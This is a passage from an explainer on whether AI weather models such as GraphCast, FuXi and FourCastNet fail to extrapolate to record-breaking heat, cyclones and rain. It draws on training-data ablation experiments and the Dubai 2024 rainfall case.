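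GraphCast could therefore identify at least one exceptional heatwave as a period of extreme heat. The score does not show whether the forecast temperatures were too low, which was the main problem in the original study. A model could get a perfect discrimination score even if every forecast during the heatwave were 5 K too cool.

### What the ensembles reveal about the original result

The ensemble studies do not overturn the finding that HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on the observed records of 2020. They tested different AI models, mostly in another year, and compared them with ECMWF's ensemble instead of HRES. Better probability forecasts from newer models do not change the errors in the values that the older models forecast.

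The studies are evidence against the broader expectation that AI ensembles would also fall behind physics-based forecasts on record-breaking weather. For heat, two operational AI ensembles did better than the raw ECMWF ensemble both on the HRES-fc0 grid and at weather stations. For cold, the evidence comes from one study on a coarse grid. For wind, the advantage depends more on the model, the lead time and the margin by which the record was broken.

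An AI ensemble could underestimate unprecedented heat and still beat an ensemble with larger faults, so Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI ensembles have trouble extrapolating. But WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen do not have a hard cap at the old record, which would have given new records no probability. They gave record heat slightly more probability than its observed frequency justified.

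The pattern is less clear for heat far beyond the old record. In the test by Van Velthoven and colleagues, ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 forecasts made two days ahead gave heat beyond a depth of 2 a probability only about two thirds of its observed frequency. U-Cast and GenCast-mini gave it more than twice its observed frequency. These errors go in opposite directions, which is evidence against a limit shared by all AI models, but the ratios are very uncertain because there were only 28 events.

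The comparison also depends on the physics-based ensemble of 2022. ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid, which may have reduced some of the local errors that worsened its results in these tests. Biegert and colleagues, whose team includes Zhang, also call for tests of other forecasting systems and years, although their October study used only single-value models.

None of this work shows why the newer AI models do better. Unlike GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, they forecast probabilities, but they also differ in design, training data and starting states. A more direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same data, once to forecast the mean and once to forecast the full range of outcomes, and compare the two versions on the same record-breaking events.

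## Whether a local record is new to an AI model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' errors on records to a failure to extrapolate. This explanation holds only if the records lie outside the models' training data. Each record is beyond the 1979–2017 range for its grid cell and month, but similar weather may have occurred elsewhere, and one of the tested models was trained on data from 2020 itself.

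### The definition of extrapolation

In machine learning, a model extrapolates when its input is far from the inputs in its training data. With one variable, this means an input above the highest training value or below the lowest. With several variables, one option is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points:

hull = { w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ : all wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 }.

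Here x₁ to xₙ are the training points and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. On a plot of two variables, the hull is the area inside a string pulled tight around all the points.

Zhang and colleagues draw this hull for August temperature and wind speed at their Californian cell. In a made-up example, the training data has only three readings: 12 °C with a wind of 1 m/s, 20 °C with 11 m/s, and 41 °C with 3 m/s. The hull is the triangle with these points as its corners. A simpler rule uses the rectangle that spans each variable's range, here 12 to 41 °C and 1 to 11 m/s.

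| New reading | Temperature | Wind speed | Outside the triangle? | Outside the rectangle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 28.5 °C | 4.5 m/s | No | No |
| Hot, windy day | 39.0 °C | 10.0 m/s | Yes | No |
| Record heat | 42.5 °C | 3.0 m/s | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary day is a weighted average of the three training readings, with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. On the hot, windy day, each value is within its past range but the combination is new. A point outside the rectangle is always outside the hull too, because no weighted average of the training temperatures can exceed the highest one. Being outside the rectangle is therefore the stricter test of novelty, and the record set uses this test by requiring at least one variable to lie beyond its own past range.

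Zhang and colleagues rejected the hull because the number of flat faces that enclose it grows rapidly with the number of variables. A computer can check a single point without listing the faces, by searching for suitable weights, but the result would be uninformative because practically every new field lies outside the hull, even on an ordinary day. A global temperature field on the ERA5 grid has 1,038,240 values, so it is a point in a space of 1,038,240 dimensions, and the 56,980 fields of the baseline period span at most 56,979 of them.

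The rectangle has a similar problem when applied to the whole globe at once. The 2020 set averages 222 heat records per test time, so the global field is probably beyond its past range somewhere on most days. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to one cell at a time.

### New for the cell or new for the model

Because the old records are monthly, a cell may have already had a record-breaking value in another month. If the old May record is 36 °C and the August record is 41 °C, a May temperature of 37 °C counts as a record in the set, even though the cell has been hotter in August. Only the combination of temperature and season is new, as with the hot, windy day in the table.

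A temperature of 42 °C may be new in one Californian cell but common in Iraq, and a global AI model does not learn a separate formula for each cell. GraphCast, for example, uses the same learned weights in different regions. Many AI weather models also rescale each input variable by its global mean and standard deviation, so 42 °C enters the model as the same number everywhere. Almost none of the 162,751 heat records would count as new if they had to be hotter than anywhere on Earth in the baseline.

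However, the global range is too lenient a test, because the same temperature can have different causes. Hot air over a desert develops differently from hot air trapped in a coastal valley, and the model's inputs indirectly indicate the location, for example through the terrain. A better test would be whether the training data include similar weather of at least the same intensity anywhere in the world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data.

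### New outcomes and new starting conditions

Machine learning defines extrapolation by a model's inputs, but events are included in the record set because of their outcomes. In the invented Californian heatwave, a one-day forecast for 00 UTC on 17 August starts from 40.6 °C, which is within the cell's past range, and has to reach 42.5 °C, which is above it. The forecast for the next day has to reach 41.7 °C, but its input of 42.5 °C is already above the range.

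The first forecast tests whether a model can produce a new extreme from familiar conditions. The second also tests how the model handles unfamiliar input. A longer forecast can involve both problems in turn, because the AI models use their own output as input for the next step. If the forecast starts in familiar weather, it reaches unfamiliar conditions only if the model produces the extreme values itself.

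Zhang and colleagues do not separate these cases. Someone could separate them with the existing forecasts by checking whether the area around each record was already above its old records when the forecast started.

### Which years each model learned from

The training periods differ between the models, so the 2020 records are not equally new to all of them.

| Model | Data it learned from | Are the 2020 records new for their cell and month? |
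|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5, 1979–2017 | Yes |
| FuXi | ERA5, 1979–2015, with 2016–2017 for validation | Yes |
| GraphCast, version used for 2020 | ERA5, 1979–2019 | Only if 2018 and 2019 were less extreme |
| Pangu-Weather, operational | The same as Pangu-Weather | Yes, compared with ERA5 |
| GraphCast, operational | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021 | No |

Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model, not to adjust its internal numbers. FuXi was therefore never fitted to the weather of 2016 and 2017, its validation years. If the old record dates from one of those years, even a value slightly below it could be new to FuXi.

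The 2020 records were not new to operational GraphCast, because its fine-tuning data included the same HRES-fc0 values that it had to forecast in the test. Forecasting them therefore required no extrapolation under the rule that defines the record set. Even so, its errors were larger than those of HRES and grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

Something other than a lack of training examples must therefore explain at least part of HRES's lead over this model. Two possible causes are training on squared error, which favours mild forecasts even for years in the training data, and reference data that resemble HRES. Both could also affect the other AI models, so those models' errors on records are weaker evidence of an extrapolation problem than they first appear.

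The 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues, in which HRES also generally did better on observed records, had no such overlap. If a lack of examples were GraphCast's main problem, it should fall further behind HRES in 2022 than in 2020. The two published studies can't be compared to check this, because they score different lead times and use different reference data, but the same code could score both years. Researchers could also test the AI models on the most extreme values from their own training years, where large underestimates could not come from extrapolation.

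### Training without the strongest cyclones

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from a model's training data and see how its forecasts change. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the available data.

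The researchers made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured the strength of a cyclone by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms:

| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything |
| noTC | No global weather states with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Rand | The same amount of data as noTC, but with all the strong tropical cyclones kept |
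| noWP | No states with such low pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | No states with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest, and a quarter of all the training data. Sun and colleagues used the Rand version to check whether having less data matters by itself. They trained each version five times from different random starting numbers, which gave 25 models. They tested these on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which made 5,100 forecasts for each version and starting phase.

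For example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. In almost all the Full and Rand forecasts, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every noTC forecast, the storm first weakened and then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

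The experiment also showed that FourCastNet had trouble both reaching unfamiliar conditions and starting from them. When noTC started a day before the storms passed the 988 hPa limit, it forecast some strengthening on the first day, but this slowed sharply near the limit and the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started a day after they had passed the limit, it forecast that they would weaken, moving back towards pressures in its training data.

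This is better evidence of an extrapolation problem than the comparison with HRES, because the Full, Rand and noTC versions have the same design and training goal and differ only in their training data. The problem did not show up in standard scores, since all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

The noTC data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Similarly, a high temperature from another place in the training data may not help a model forecast a heatwave with different causes.

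Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean helped. The noWP and noNA versions forecast that all the storms in their missing regions would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. If FourCastNet's forecasts were capped near the most extreme local value, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for the models in their study, noWP's forecasts for the western Pacific should have gone no lower than about 988 hPa. Without local examples, however, noWP did about as well as the Full version on only three of the 13 storms there.

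The experiment is limited evidence about the record set because it covers one early model and one type of weather, and the gap between the training limit and a Category 5 storm is large. Many events in the record set only slightly exceed the old record, and a model that cannot extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 might still forecast a heat record broken by 0.5 K.

### Dubai's rain in 2024

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) investigates why GraphCast forecast the April 2024 rain in Dubai so well. It distinguishes extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker events, from "translocation", in which it learns from similar events in other regions that were at least as strong.

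In ERA5, the rain averaged over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around Dubai peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in 1979–2021 was 33 mm. The forecast peaks were approximately as follows:

| Forecast | Peak rain in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | 25 mm |

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and its physics-based model also forecast the event well.

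The wind, humidity and pressure around Dubai were each within their past local ranges, so a rule that checks them one at a time would have classed the conditions as familiar. The combination of strong southerly wind and very moist air was new, because it carried more moisture northwards than any earlier event there. Across the northern hemisphere, however, the training data contained many similar storms with as much moisture transport and at least as much rain.

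In the first version of the study, from May 2025, the researchers inferred from this that GraphCast had learned from storms elsewhere. They considered retraining the model without those storms too expensive. For a revised version, they instead fine-tuned GraphCast on data from 2008–2017 in which they had capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai region at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms, the cap should have made little difference.

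The forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. The model still forecast the large-scale wind and pressure pattern correctly, and its global accuracy in 72 test cases from 2024 hardly changed. The forecast of extreme rain in Dubai therefore depended on what GraphCast had learned about rain elsewhere.

The experiment capped the rain in GraphCast's training data but left the storms in. GraphCast therefore trained on many powerful storms with no more than 30 mm of rain and learned a false upper limit. If the storms had been removed instead, it would have had no examples of heavy rain, but it would not have learned from storms with falsely low rainfall either. The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast learns across regions, but weaker evidence that it could not have extrapolated to heavy rain without examples.

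In the Dubai experiment, five passes through ten years of data were enough to remove almost half of a forecast extreme. This weakens the argument that GraphCast's developers fine-tuned the operational version too briefly for the 2020 records to affect its forecasts much, although lowering a model's extremes may be easier than raising them.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites the Dubai study under a new title, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The University of Chicago, where Sun works, described the same idea for the public in October 2026 in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. The experiments show only that such predictions are possible, because they cover one rainstorm and one type of cyclone. Nobody has sorted the events in the record set by whether the training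 data contain similar weather elsewhere. If learning from other regions helps with heat, the AI models should have smaller errors on the records that have such precedents.

### Underestimates of familiar extremes

AI models can also underestimate extremes within their training range. In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues looked at five of the heaviest rain events from similar storms in 2020–2023. Each brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm maximum for such storms in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, the forecast peak was close to 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5.

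These events were rare but not unprecedented, so the errors may have causes other than a failure to extrapolate. A model may have too few examples of such heavy rain to learn from. Another possible cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns better than fine detail. Training on squared error also smooths forecasts, because a forecast that puts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly forecast.

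Five days ahead, FuXi forecast a peak of about 25 mm for Dubai, which was below the old local maximum, as if that record were a cap. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm. The event was equally new to the model in both cases, so novelty alone cannot explain the low five-day forecast. Smoothing may also have lowered it, because FuXi's maps lose fine detail as the lead time grows, even though it uses the same network for both lead times.

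Temperature varies more smoothly from place to place than rain, so smoothing should matter less for heat records and more for wind records. In the record study, HRES's advantage over the AI models is also largest at short lead times, when smoothing is weakest. Smoothing therefore does not fully explain the AI models' errors on heat.

### Tests of possible remedies

Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to the training data. As evidence that this could work, they cite FourCastNet, which forecasts strong cyclones much better when its training data include them. That result comes from comparing the Full and noTC versions, and the cyclones came from ERA5, not from a simulation. It shows that relevant examples help, but a model might learn less from simulated storms, or learn their flaws.

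Researchers can already simulate such storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) and produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. In the cyclone study, Sun and colleagues warn that it is unclear how to add artificial cyclones to realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts. A good test would be to add simulated strong cyclones to the noTC data, retrain the model, and check whether it can forecast real ones.

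A generative model may not need examples of the most extreme events to generate them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, an AI model that generates rainstorms. The researchers withheld the most severe storms from its training data, then used it to generate 32 versions of each one from the storm's initial rainfall. Many of the generated storms were more extreme than those left in the training data. However, the researchers had set StormGen to produce storms of an extreme type, so the test doesn't show that it can predict when one will occur. The result fits with the evidence that AI ensembles can give records a realistic probability.

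Another proposal is to make AI models obey physical laws. The cyclone study offers an indirect test of this, using a balance that holds approximately in tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind circling it, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. In this equation, the inward push from the pressure difference balances the outward effects of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation.

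ERA5's cyclones follow this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts break it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The Full version breaks it about as badly as noTC, even though it forecasts strong cyclones far better. So breaking the balance probably isn't why noTC fails, and enforcing it might not help. Sun and colleagues did not test other physical constraints, so this result is little evidence about whether those would help.

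Hybrid systems, which combine AI with a physics-based model, have had some success in practice. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports a test by Xu and colleagues on the North China floods of July 2023. They ran WRF, a physics-based model for a limited region, and took the weather at the region's edges from either GFS, a global physics-based model, or Pangu-Weather, an AI model. Forecasts of rain above 400 mm were useful up to 3 days ahead with GFS and up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather.

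In this arrangement, the AI model supplies the large-scale weather pattern and the physics-based model calculates the local rain. That could suit events like the one in Dubai, where the rain broke records but the pressure pattern was within its past range. It would help less in a heatwave whose large-scale pattern is itself unprecedented. A single flood is also too little evidence to show how well the approach works for records in general.
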